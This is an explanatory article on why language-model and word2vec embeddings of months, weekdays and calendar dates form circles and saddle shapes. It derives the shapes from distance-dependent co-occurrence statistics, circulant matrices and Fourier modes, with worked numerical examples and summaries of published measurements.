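# Why words for cyclic concepts form circles: translation-symmetric co-occurrence and Fourier modes

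## Circles in language models and the statistics behind word embeddings

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Each word enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Every layer turns that vector into a new one, called a hidden state. A vector also marks a point in space, so we can look at the shape formed by the points for a group of related words. The months of the year form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. The days of the week form their own circle.

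Language models are trained to predict words in ordinary text. Nobody programs them to arrange the months in a circle, and the training doesn't reward them for doing so. The circle must come from the text itself or from the way models learn from it.

### Calendar circles and calendar sums

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported the circles while arguing against the common view that models store each concept along a single straight direction, where one number measures how much of the concept is present. A circle needs two such numbers. To find such features without deciding in advance what to look for, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt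 the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found rings for weekdays and months.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Meta's Llama 3 8B, which also has the circles, answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125. Both did worse on questions about weekdays, where Llama got 29 of 49 right and Mistral got 31. GPT-2 got only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions right, although its circles are well formed.

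They also changed positions on the circle directly in the two larger models. In a prompt about one month, they replaced the month's position on the circle with another month's, and replaced the rest of the hidden state at that word with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the new month almost as much as swapping in the complete hidden state from a prompt about that month. The effect was clearest for weekdays.

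Although these models read the month off the circle, they may not add by moving round it, and at least one model does not. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, gets 14, and only then turns 14 into February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the hidden state from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the sum without reducing it modulo 12 (or, oddly, the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The circle is present at the word "August" in many successive layers, but at the end of the prompt, where the model adds in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. They make no claim about other models.

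Arithmetic therefore looks like a poor explanation of why the circle exists, since GPT-2 has the circle but cannot do the sums, and Llama-3.1-8B has it but does the sums another way. The months also form a circle in a much simpler kind of model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues made embeddings for 25,000 words using only counts of which words appear near each other on Wikipedia. This kind of model has no layers or sense of word order, and it doesn't answer questions. Given the counts, one can work out what it learns with pencil and paper. No such derivation exists for large language models, so the case for the same explanation rests on how closely their circles resemble the ones from the counts.

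### Counting which words appear together

The raw material is a tally. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues took the English Wikipedia of November 2023, some 2.72 billion words after cleaning, and went through it with a window that reaches 16 words to either side. A neighbour right beside a word adds 16 to the tally for that pair, a neighbour two places away adds 15, and so on down to 1 at the edge of the window. In "the river froze in january and thawed in march", the two months stand four places apart, so the pair january–march gains 13. (The exact window and weights matter little to the results. These imitate word2vec, a well-known embedding program.)

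The co-occurrence probability P(i, j) of words i and j is their share of all the word pairs counted. Summing P(i, j) over every word j gives P(i), the probability of word i.

The co-occurrence probability of two words mostly reflects how common each word is. "January" appears near "the" far more often than near "February" because "the" is so common. It is therefore more useful to compare the co-occurrence probability with P(i)P(j), the probability the pair would have if words occurred independently. If two months each have probability one in a thousand, they would co-occur by chance in one of every million pairs. If they actually co-occur in three of every million, the ratio to chance is 3.

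Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / P(i)P(j) ]

Church and Hanks introduced pointwise mutual information to language processing around 1990, and it has been a standard measure of word association since. It is positive for pairs of words that occur together more often than chance predicts, zero for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative for pairs that do so less often. Its weakness is that most pairs never occur together, even in a very large text, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

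The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M* for short, avoids this. It is a table with a row and a column for every word, and its entries are

M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) ]

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the observed and the chance probability. For ordinary pairs the two measures hardly differ, since PMI equals M* plus a correction of about M* cubed over twelve. They part company only at the extremes, where M* can never leave the range from −2 to 2:

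| Ratio to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.81 |

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, adjusts vectors as it runs through the text instead of building such a table. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. For every pair that occurs in the text, training raises the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of the centre word's centre vector and the neighbour's neighbour vector. It also lowers the inner product for k random pairs.

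*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) shows that if word2vec's training could set every inner product independently, each would settle at the PMI of the pair minus log k. Word2vec thus implicitly factorizes the PMI matrix, meaning that it finds vectors whose inner products reproduce the matrix's entries.

But training cannot set every inner product independently. With 10,000 words there are about 50 million pairs to match, while 200 numbers per word give only 2 million adjustable numbers. Some entries must therefore be wrong, and Levy and Goldberg's result does not determine which ones. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) notes the empirical fact that vectors of about 300 dimensions can closely approximate the PMI matrix, and offers a theory of why. Yet the obvious method, a least-squares fit to PMI, gives bad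 embeddings because the fit is dominated by the very large negative entries for pairs of words that almost never occur together.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got round this by simplifying the training objective first and solving it afterwards. They gave each word a single vector and replaced the objective by its Taylor approximation for small inner products. Leaving aside the weights that word2vec puts on different pairs, the cost of giving a pair the inner product s is then

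P(i, j) (s²/4 − s) + P(i)P(j) (s²/4 + s)

The −s in the left-hand term raises the inner product in proportion to how often the pair actually occurs. The +s in the right-hand term lowers it in proportion to how often the pair would occur by chance, and the squared terms keep s from growing without bound. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 2[P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)], which is M*(i, j). The denominator comes from the squared terms.

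If every pair has equal weight, the total loss is, up to constants, the sum of squared differences between the inner products and the entries of M*. A standard theorem about eigenvectors then gives the best fit with a limited number of dimensions. Equal weighting is a real simplification, though word2vec comes close to it by skipping very frequent words.

An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor that scales the list is the eigenvalue. For example, a table for the two words "january" and "february" might have 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. Multiplying it by the list (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4), so that eigenvector has eigenvalue 0.4. Eigenvectors are usually scaled to length one, which here makes every entry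 about 0.71 or −0.71.

The theorem tells us to keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as many as there are dimensions, and to read the embeddings off them:

coordinate m of word i = (entry i of eigenvector m) × √|eigenvalue m|

In the example, "january" gets (0.89, 0.45) and "february" gets (0.89, −0.45). Their inner product is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the table. If only one coordinate is allowed, the best summary gives both words 0.89, which captures what the two months share but no longer distinguishes them.

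The formula uses the eigenvalue's absolute value because M* for real text has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. One vector per word cannot reproduce the negative eigenvalues, since no vector has a negative squared length. With two vectors per word, as in word2vec itself, the minus sign can go into the neighbour vector, so the word's own vector depends only on the eigenvalue's absolute value.

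Karkada, Simon and colleagues tested how much the simplifications matter on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary, 200-dimensional embeddings and a standard set of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?). Word2vec solved 68.0% of the analogies, and embeddings computed directly from M*, without training, solved 66.3%. The least-squares fit to PMI solved 8.4%, and setting the negative entries to zero raised this to 50.6%. The leading directions in word2vec's embeddings also closely match the leading eigenvectors of M*. Gradient training from small starting values learns these eigenvectors one after another, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The study did not test embeddings at the largest scales or compare against other embedding methods, but the match is close enough for M* to serve as a working account of word2vec.

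### Reading a shape from a table

The Gram matrix of a set of words is the table of inner products between all pairs of their embeddings. It determines every length and angle in the set, and therefore its shape, but not its orientation in space. If the embeddings have enough dimensions, and ignoring the complication about negative eigenvalues, the Gram matrix of the twelve months is the block of M* where the months' rows and columns cross. This block is symmetric, so just 78 numbers determine the shape that the months form.

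The months' embeddings have a part in common because the months are all dates and appear in the same sort of sentence. Centring removes this common part, which is mostly irrelevant here, by subtracting the average embedding of the set from each member. In the two-word example, the average is (0.89, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.45) and (0, −0.45), which represent only the difference between January and February.

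The first principal component of the centred points is the direction in which they spread out most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. As before, each coordinate is an eigenvector entry times the square root of an eigenvalue, but the eigenvectors now belong to the centred Gram matrix of the months alone. They differ from the leading eigenvectors of the full table, which covers the whole vocabulary. Those correspond to the broad topics of Wikipedia, such as biography, government and geography, and have little to do with the calendar.

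A picture of the months on a circle plots two principal components, not necessarily the top two. In the groups that Engels and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders, the ring usually lies in the second and third components, because the first measures how strongly the feature is active and appears in the plots as the radius of the ring.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the circle to a symmetry in the month block of M*. How much more or less often two months co-occur than chance would predict depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are sines and cosines, and plotting a sine against a cosine of the same frequency puts the months on a circle.

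## Why co-occurrence that depends on cyclic distance gives circles

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and measure the distance between two months in steps along the shorter way round the year. December is then one step from January, and no two months are more than six steps apart. Translation symmetry means that the entry of M* for months j and m depends on nothing but this distance:

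M*(j, m) = C(distance between j and m)

The function C is the kernel. For the months, it has seven values, C(0) to C(6), while an arbitrary symmetric table of twelve words can have 78.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio of co-occurrence to chance, P(j, m)/P(j)P(m), depends only on distance. The raw counts need not, so a month that appears often in Wikipedia can co-occur with all the others more than a rarely mentioned one does. The ratio determines each entry of M*, so the entries also depend only on distance.

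### Waves as eigenvectors

As an example, let C(0) to C(6) be 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements. The first three rows of the table are then:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
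| Feb | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mar | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant.

Multiplying a list of twelve monthly values by this table replaces each value with a weighted sum of all twelve, where the weights depend only on how far away each month is. Suppose each month's value is the previous month's value times a fixed factor. Each term in February's sum is then that factor times the corresponding term in January's sum, so February's sum is that factor times January's. The same is true of every other pair of consecutive months, so the new list is a multiple of the original. The original list is therefore an eigenvector of the table.

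The steps also have to close up. Twelve steps forward lead back to the starting month, so the factor multiplied by itself twelve times must give 1. Among ordinary numbers only 1 and −1 will do. Complex numbers supply the rest, because exp(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ is a point on a circle of radius 1 at the angle θ, and multiplying by it turns another such point through θ. (Here i is the square root of −1.) A turn of k twelfths of a full circle, for any whole number k, comes back to the start after twelve steps. For a ring of n concepts the candidate eigenvectors are therefore

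v(m) = exp(2πikm/n)

Substituting this list into the product with the table gives, for month j,

Σ C(distance between j and m) exp(2πikm/n), summed over all months m

Now write m as j + d, where d counts the steps forward from j and runs from 0 to n − 1. If j + d runs past December, it continues from January, where the wave has the same value because k is a whole number. The part of the exponential that depends on j comes out of the sum:

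exp(2πikj/n) × Σ C(d) exp(2πikd/n)

The left-hand factor is v(j), the value that was there before. The sum on the right is the same for every month, so it is the eigenvalue. In that sum C(7) means C(5), since seven steps forward lead to the same month as five steps back, and likewise C(d) = C(n − d) throughout. The terms for d and n − d have equal weights and opposite sines, so the imaginary parts cancel and leave a real number:

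λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n), summed over d = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

This is a textbook result. *Discovering Transforms* (2018), a tutorial on circulant matrices, states more generally that the eigenvalues are the discrete Fourier transform of the row that defines the matrix. The n waves, for k = 0 to n − 1, are orthogonal, so they form a complete set of eigenvectors.

Every circulant table of a given size has the same waves as eigenvectors, whatever its entries. The kernel, estimated from the text, affects only the eigenvalues, which are the weights of the waves.

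### From waves to circles

Changing k to −k runs the wave backwards through the year, and at the months the wave for −k is the same as the wave for n − k. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so λₖ and λ₋ₖ are equal. Any combination of two eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is again an eigenvector. Adding the waves for k and −k gives twice a cosine, and subtracting them gives 2i times a sine, so the real lists cos(2πkm/n) and sin(2πkm/n) are also eigenvectors with eigenvalue λₖ. They span a two-dimensional space called the Fourier plane of frequency k.

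The squared entries of each list add up to n/2, so scaling it to length one means multiplying it by √(2/n). With the factor √λₖ that turns eigenvector entries into embedding coordinates, month m lies in the Fourier plane of frequency k at

√(2λₖ/n) × ( cos(2πkm/n), sin(2πkm/n) )

This is a point at angle 2πkm/n on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/n). For k = 1 and n = 12, each month is 30 degrees past the previous one, so the twelve months go around the circle once in calendar order.

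The starting angle is arbitrary. The list cos(2πkm/n − φ) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue for every phase φ, because it is a combination of the sine and the cosine. The table's entries depend only on the distance between months, so nothing in it makes January the start of the year. Different programs for finding eigenvectors may return different perpendicular pairs in the plane, but the resulting pictures show the same circle, up to a rotation or reflection.

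The frequency k = 0 is one of two that have no partner. Its wave is constant, so it adds the same number to the embedding of every month. Every other wave sums to zero over the year, so the average embedding consists only of this constant part. Centring subtracts the average, which removes k = 0 and leaves the other waves unchanged. In a general table, unlike on the ring, the constant list is not an eigenvector, and centring also changes the eigenvectors.

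The other exception is k = n/2, which exists only if n is even. Its cosine alternates between 1 and −1 from month to month and its sine is zero at every month, so this frequency has one dimension instead of two. The squared entries of the alternating list add up to n, not n/2, so the months lie at plus or minus √(λₖ/n) on a line. The twelve dimensions of the month table divide into one for k = 0, two each for k = 1 to 5, and one for k = 6. The seven dimensions for weekdays divide into one for k = 0 and two each for k = 1 to 3.

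### The example in numbers

For the kernel in the table above, the first eigenvalue after the constant one is

λ₁ = 1 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.866 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 − 0 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.866) + 0.1 = 2.61

The factor 2 is there because there are two months at each distance from 1 to 5, but only one at distance 6. The same sum for the other frequencies gives:

| k | λₖ | Radius | Share of centred variance | Where the months lie |
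|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | – | removed by centring | all at one point |
| 1 | 2.61 | 0.66 | 56% | 12 points in calendar order |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 19% | 6 points, January together with July |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 11% | 4 points, January together with May and September |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 6% | 3 points, January together with April, July and October |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 4% | 12 points, in the order January, June, November, April, ... |
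| 6 | 0.30 | ±0.16 | 3% | 2 points, alternate months together |

The centred variance is the sum of the eigenvalues excluding k = 0, with those for k = 1 to 5 counted twice. It equals 9.3, and the first plane accounts for just over half of it.

The picture leaves out most of the distance between neighbouring months. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2C(0) − 2C(d), which is 2.2 for January and July and 0.8 for January and February. The main circle contributes 1.74 (79%) of the first but only 0.12 (15%) of the second. The five higher frequencies contribute the rest of the January and February distance in fairly equal amounts, so together they distinguish one month from the next more than the main circle does.

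### The saddle

A three-dimensional plot adds one more eigenvector to the main circle. In the example, this is one of the k = 2 pair, say the cosine. A month at angle θ on the circle then has height 0.39 cos 2θ, so January and July are 0.39 above the plane of the circle, and April and October are 0.39 below it.

On the main circle x = 0.66 cos θ and y = 0.66 sin θ. Since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, the height works out as

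z = 0.89 × (x² − y²)

which is the equation of a saddle. Seen from straight above, the months still form a perfect circle. Seen from the side, the ring curves up at two opposite ends and down at the other two, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Earlier work had noticed this shape in language models, and Karkada and colleagues plotted it for their "Calendar Pringles". In musical terms the yearly wave is the fundamental and the half-yearly wave its first overtone.

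The other half of the k = 2 pair gives the height 0.39 sin 2θ, which is the same saddle rotated by 45 degrees. The full embedding has both, but a three-dimensional plot can show only one. If the symmetry is exact, the phase of the second frequency is as arbitrary as that of the first, and so is the choice of months at the high points. A saddle with January and July at the top therefore doesn't show that those months are special in the text.

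Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) derive the same shape in a different way in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They prove a result for tables with any finite symmetry group. The months are their simplest case, where the group is the twelve shifts of the calendar. For groups of this kind, the general theory gives the Fourier modes, and the crisp again consists of a wave on top of a circular base.

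### Co-occurrence that decays exponentially

If the kernel follows a known formula, one number determines all the radii. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fits the co-occurrence of month names in Wikipedia well, except on the diagonal of the table, and they solved for the radii in that case.

They place the year on a line from −1 to 1, so that it has length 2, and let co-occurrence fall off as exp(−distance/σ). A mention of April near January may refer to the January before it, to the one after, or to one in some other year. The kernel therefore adds up the contributions of all the repeated years:

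C(Δx) = Σ exp(−|Δx + 2r|/σ), summed over all whole numbers r

Let q = exp(−2/(σn)), the factor by which co-occurrence falls with each month. The wave looks the same in every year, so adding up the repeated years and then summing over the twelve months amounts to one sum along an endless row of months. In this sum the month s steps away has weight q to the power |s|:

λₖ = Σ q^|s| cos(2πks/n), summed over all whole numbers s

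This is a geometric series in disguise, because the cosine is the real part of exp(2πiks/n), and each term is the one before times q exp(2πik/n). Summing it in both directions gives

λₖ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/n) + q²)

The numerator is the same for all frequencies. The denominator grows steadily as k goes from 0 to n/2, so the eigenvalues are all positive and decrease as frequency increases. An exponential kernel therefore always gives a ring in calendar order, with the saddle next.

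If the ring has many closely spaced points, as it does for the days of the year, multiplying λₖ by the spacing 2/n gives a simpler expression in the limit:

2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²)

At high frequencies this falls as 1/k², and the radius of the circle falls as 1/k. Plotting coordinates from two different planes against each other produces looping curves called Lissajous figures. Karkada and colleagues joined date phrases such as "January 1" into single words, made embeddings for all 365 dates, and found curves of the predicted kind.

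The exact formula also tells us how the variance divides between the planes. For twelve months, the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) is 6σ months. Working out the shares for several such distances gives:

| Decay distance | q | Share of the first circle | Share of the second circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.37 | 35% | 23% |
| 2 months | 0.61 | 50% | 21% |
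| 3 months | 0.72 | 56% | 19% |
| 6 months | 0.85 | 61% | 17% |
| limit of no decay | 1 | 63% | 17% |

The more slowly co-occurrence decays, the more of the variance lies in the first circle. A kernel that drops off within a month has a sharp peak, which requires many frequencies, while one that declines gently over half a year looks more like a single yearly wave. Only a cosine kernel would put all of the centred variance in the first circle. Even a very slow exponential has a corner at distance zero, and at least 37% of the centred variance remains outside the first circle.

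A circle's share can grow even as the circle shrinks. As the decay slows, the kernel flattens, the months become harder to tell apart, and all the circles shrink towards a point. In the limiting formula, λ₁ is greatest at σ = 1/π, a decay distance of about two months.

An earlier derivation of the ring contains the same kernel without naming it. To explain how children learn categories, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The networks learn to predict the features of items, such as whether a canary can fly. For one artificial data set, they arranged 20 items in a ring, linked each item to its two neighbours, and drew random features so that linked items tend to share them. The covariance matrix of the items is circulant,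 so the network represents the items with Fourier modes.

With their link strength of 0.7 and their term of 0.09 for variation unrelated to the ring, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to 1/(1.49 − 1.4 cos(2πk/20)). Since 1.49 = 1 + 0.7² and 1.4 = 2 × 0.7, this is exactly the formula above with q = 0.7. Links between immediate neighbours are therefore enough to produce an exponential kernel around the whole ring, without any rule for how more distant items relate. This makes the exponential form in Wikipedia less surprising, though it doesn't show that the form arises this way there.

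Saxe and colleagues showed how a ring of items leads to Fourier modes in a trained network, but their items and features were artificial. Karkada and colleagues gave evidence that counts from ordinary text have the required symmetry, and connected those counts to the embeddings.

### When another frequency leads

The derivation guarantees circles, but the largest one has the months in calendar order only if λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue after centring.

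*Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (Recanati, Kerdreux and d'Aspremont, 2018) studies how to recover a hidden order from a table of similarities, a problem archaeologists first met when dating graves by the objects the graves had in common. In the circular version, the table is circulant but its rows and columns have been shuffled. The paper proves that if the kernel never rises with distance, no nonzero frequency has a larger eigenvalue than k = 1. Plotting the two leading nonconstant eigenvectors then places the items at equal angles round a circle in their true order. The order of the months, for example, can be recovered from their similarities alone.

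To see why, it helps to write a kernel that never rises with distance as a sum of windows, each giving equal weight to all months within some distance and none to the others. Adding a constant to the whole kernel affects only k = 0. The eigenvalue of a window is a sum of cosines at evenly spaced angles. When k = 1, these angles bunch together on one arc, so the cosines reinforce one another as much as they can. At higher k, the angles spread out around the circle and much of the sum cancels.

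A text full of half-yearly reports, which pair June with December and January with July, could produce a kernel that breaks the condition. Suppose C(0) to C(6) are 1, 0.3, 0, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The table is still circulant, but λ₂ is 2.2 and λ₁ only 0.75. In the first two principal components, the months form a hexagon with two at each corner. The frequencies k = 4 and k = 6 also have larger eigenvalues (1.0 each) than k = 1, so the calendar ring appears only in the sixth and seventh components.

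The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a ring in calendar order. In the worked example, raising C(6) lowers λ₁ and raises λ₂ by the same amount. C(6) would have to rise from −0.1 to about 0.76 before λ₂ exceeded λ₁, and by then months six apart would co-occur more strongly than neighbours do. A modest bump in the kernel therefore doesn't change the order of the ring. In other domains, nearest neighbours do co-occur less than more distant items. For musical chords, the k = 5 eigenvalue is the largest, so the largest ring is the circle of fifths.

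### Negative eigenvalues

The radius √(2λₖ/n) is real only if λₖ is not negative, and the symmetry doesn't ensure that. C(0), which measures how often a month occurs near another mention of itself, is the entry most likely to break this condition. Writers may repeat a month's name for reasons that have little to do with the calendar, so C(0) need not follow the pattern at other distances.

Changing C(0) adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. It leaves the waves, their order and the gaps between them as they were, but it can push small eigenvalues below zero. If C(0) in the worked example is 0.6 instead of 1, all the eigenvalues drop by 0.4:

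| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(0) = 1 | 2.70 | 2.61 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| C(0) = 0.6 | 2.30 | 2.21 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.10 |

Which modes appear depends on the type of embedding. A symmetric factorization uses one vector per word, so it can't reproduce negative eigenvalues, and its best fit leaves out k = 4, 5 and 6. This leaves the constant part and three circles for the months.

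With separate centre and neighbour vectors, the factorization is asymmetric, and the centre vectors keep these waves, with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. The circle for k = 5 then has radius √(2 × 0.21/12) = 0.19, larger than the 0.13 of the circle for k = 3. The Gram matrix of the centre vectors is now the absolute value of the month table, which has the same eigenvectors as the table but no minus signs on its eigenvalues. For the whole vocabulary, this matrix is |M*|.

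The main ring barely changes, since λ₁ is far from zero either way. But the minus signs do limit what we can infer about the text from a ring. If we reverse the sign of every entry in the worked example, so that neighbouring months tend not to appear together and opposite months do, an asymmetric factorization will produce the same ring in the same order, and only the neighbour vectors will differ.

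In the asymmetric case, if the centre and neighbour vectors reproduce the table, one can stretch all the centre vectors in some direction and shrink the neighbour vectors to match without changing any inner product. The fit alone therefore doesn't determine whether the vectors form a circle or an ellipse, but training does. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the centre vectors, and W′ the same for the neighbour vectors. Karkada and colleagues note that gradient descent in very small steps never changes the difference between WᵀW and W′ᵀW′. If the neighbour vectors start out as a rotated copy of the centre vectors, this difference is zero and stays zero, so neither set is stretched relative to the other and the circle is round. If both sets start out small, the difference stays small and the circle is very nearly round.

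In real text, one must take the absolute value of the whole 25,000-word table M* before cutting out the block for the months. Karkada and colleagues therefore split M* into a part M⁺ with the positive eigenvalues and a part M⁻ with the negative ones, so that M* = M⁺ − M⁻ and |M*| = M⁺ + M⁻. If the month blocks of both parts depend only on distance, with kernels C⁺ and C⁻, then the embeddings have the kernel C⁺ + C⁻, and the derivation still holds with this sum in place of C. The month block of |M*| is a Gram matrix, so none of its eigenvalues can be negative.

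The counts for the twelve months give C⁺ − C⁻, but finding C⁺ + C⁻ requires the eigenvectors of the whole table. Karkada and colleagues predicted the shapes from the difference, which is easier to find. As a result, their predictions get the frequencies and relative sizes of the circles right but typically miss their absolute size.

### Too few dimensions

So far the embeddings have had as many dimensions as the rank of the table. In practice they have far fewer, so they lose the weak waves. This can be harmless or destroy the ring, depending on which waves are lost.

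If the twelve months in the worked example are the whole vocabulary, then without centring, a one-dimensional embedding has room only for the constant wave, and all the months coincide. Three dimensions also fit the complete yearly pair, so the months form a ring. A fourth dimension adds one half of the k = 2 pair, which bends the ring into a saddle. This saddle is the shape of the whole embedding, not just of a plot of it, because the months vary along no other dimension.

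A two-dimensional embedding keeps only one wave of the yearly pair, because the constant wave takes up the other dimension. The months then lie on a line. If the yearly wave is the cosine, January is at one end and July at the other, February has the same embedding as December, and March has the same embedding as November. Any other phase would fit equally well, because the squared error is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues left out, and these are the same for every phase. Another training run from different starting values could therefore give January the same embedding as February, and December the same embedding as March.

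Such an embedding is one of infinitely many equally good ones, and its details carry no information about the text. Karkada and colleagues therefore assume, in their proofs about embeddings with few dimensions, that the cut falls between two different eigenvalues. In real text the two eigenvalues of a pair are never exactly equal, so the fit has a single best answer, but small irregularities in the counts determine which of the ring's two dimensions the embedding keeps.

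Stopping training early also leaves out weak modes, but it is less likely to split a sine and cosine pair. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, like embeddings trained on M*, learn the strongest modes first, each in a rather sudden step. If correlations fall with distance round the ring, they learn the broadest distinctions first and finer ones later. The sine and cosine of one frequency are equally strong, so a network learns them at about the same time and is likely to have both or neither when training stops. A hidden layer with too few neurons sets a hard limit on the number of modes, as the number of embedding dimensions does. Such a network does best by keeping the strongest modes that fit, even if the last of them is half of a pair.

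With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the cut keeps only some eigenvectors of the full table, and the months are just twelve of those words. Whether the ring remains then depends on how strongly the yearly cycle shows up in the other words.

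## How closely months, weekdays and hours in real text fit the symmetry

The derivation assumes a co-occurrence table whose entries depend only on distance, and no real text produces such a table exactly. Even if writers treated all months alike, chance would make January and February co-occur slightly more or less often than November and December. For months, researchers have checked how closely the table follows a single kernel and how closely the embeddings follow the circles that kernel predicts. There is much less evidence about weekdays and clock hours.

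### The month table in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues made the largest count, from the 3.37 million Wikipedia articles of at least 200 words. The month block of the resulting M* looks circulant.

The block's average entry at each separation closely follows the exponential kernel with its repeated years, except at separation zero. A plot of these averages includes bars for one standard deviation across the months.

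They made the same plots for |M*|, on which the embeddings depend, and for its parts M⁺ and M⁻. In Wikipedia, the month block is circulant in all three, as it is in M*, though a circulant block in M* doesn't guarantee this.

The misfit at separation zero has little effect. If every diagonal entry differs from the formula by the same amount κ, multiplying a list by the table adds κ times that list to the result. Like any change in C(0), this shifts every eigenvalue by κ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

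The months keep their angles on every circle, but the radii change from √(2λ/n) to √(2(λ + κ)/n), and the radii of weaker circles change by a larger factor. In the worked example, lowering the diagonal from 1 to 0.6 raises the ratio of the first radius to the second from 1.7 to 2.1. An error that varied from month to month would be more serious because it would break the symmetry and mix the waves.

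### The 365 dates

The embeddings that Karkada and colleagues made for the 365 calendar dates allow a finer test of the curve than twelve points do. They turned each date into a single word, so the shared "January" in "January 1" and "January 2" does not make the two embeddings more similar.

The theory predicts the shape of a plot of any two coordinates. Plotting the yearly cosine against the half-yearly sine should give a figure of eight. Plotting it against the half-yearly cosine should give an arc of a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, with the dates moving along the arc and back over the year. The dates do trace Lissajous curves of this family, with the frequencies and proportions that the exponential kernel predicts.

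This is evidence about the embeddings, and only indirectly about the counts. For the dates, Karkada and colleagues show the curves but don't plot co-occurrence against distance. Such a plot would cover 183 separations and summarize a table with 66,795 distinct entries.

### A smaller text with a numerical test

Storan and colleagues measured the fit on text8, a text 160 times smaller. It consists of the first 100 million characters of a cleaned copy of English Wikipedia, or about 17 million words. They used the same window and weights, and kept "may" only where the surrounding words suggested the month. Each month then occurs between 2,771 and 3,650 times. In a text of this length, two words with 3,000 mentions each would fall within 16 words of each other only about 17 times by chance, so sampling noise must make the table less smooth.

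The averages of the entries at each separation explain 87% of the variation among the individual entries (R² = 0.87, where 1 would mean exact symmetry). Averages fitted in the same way to unrelated numbers would reach only about 0.08. The unexplained 0.13 combines sampling noise with real differences between months, and R² alone can't separate the two.

Next they compared the eigenvectors of the centred table with the Fourier planes. They measured purity, the share of an eigenvector's squared length that lies in the plane of a single frequency. A random direction would have a purity of about 0.17.

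| Principal component | Eigenvalue | Frequency | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | k = 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.59 | k = 1 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | k = 2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.76 | k = 2 | 0.88 |

Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues of each pair equal, but the first two differ by 0.58, almost as much as the second and third, which differ by 0.71. One might not guess from the eigenvalues alone that the components come in pairs, though the purities make this much clearer.

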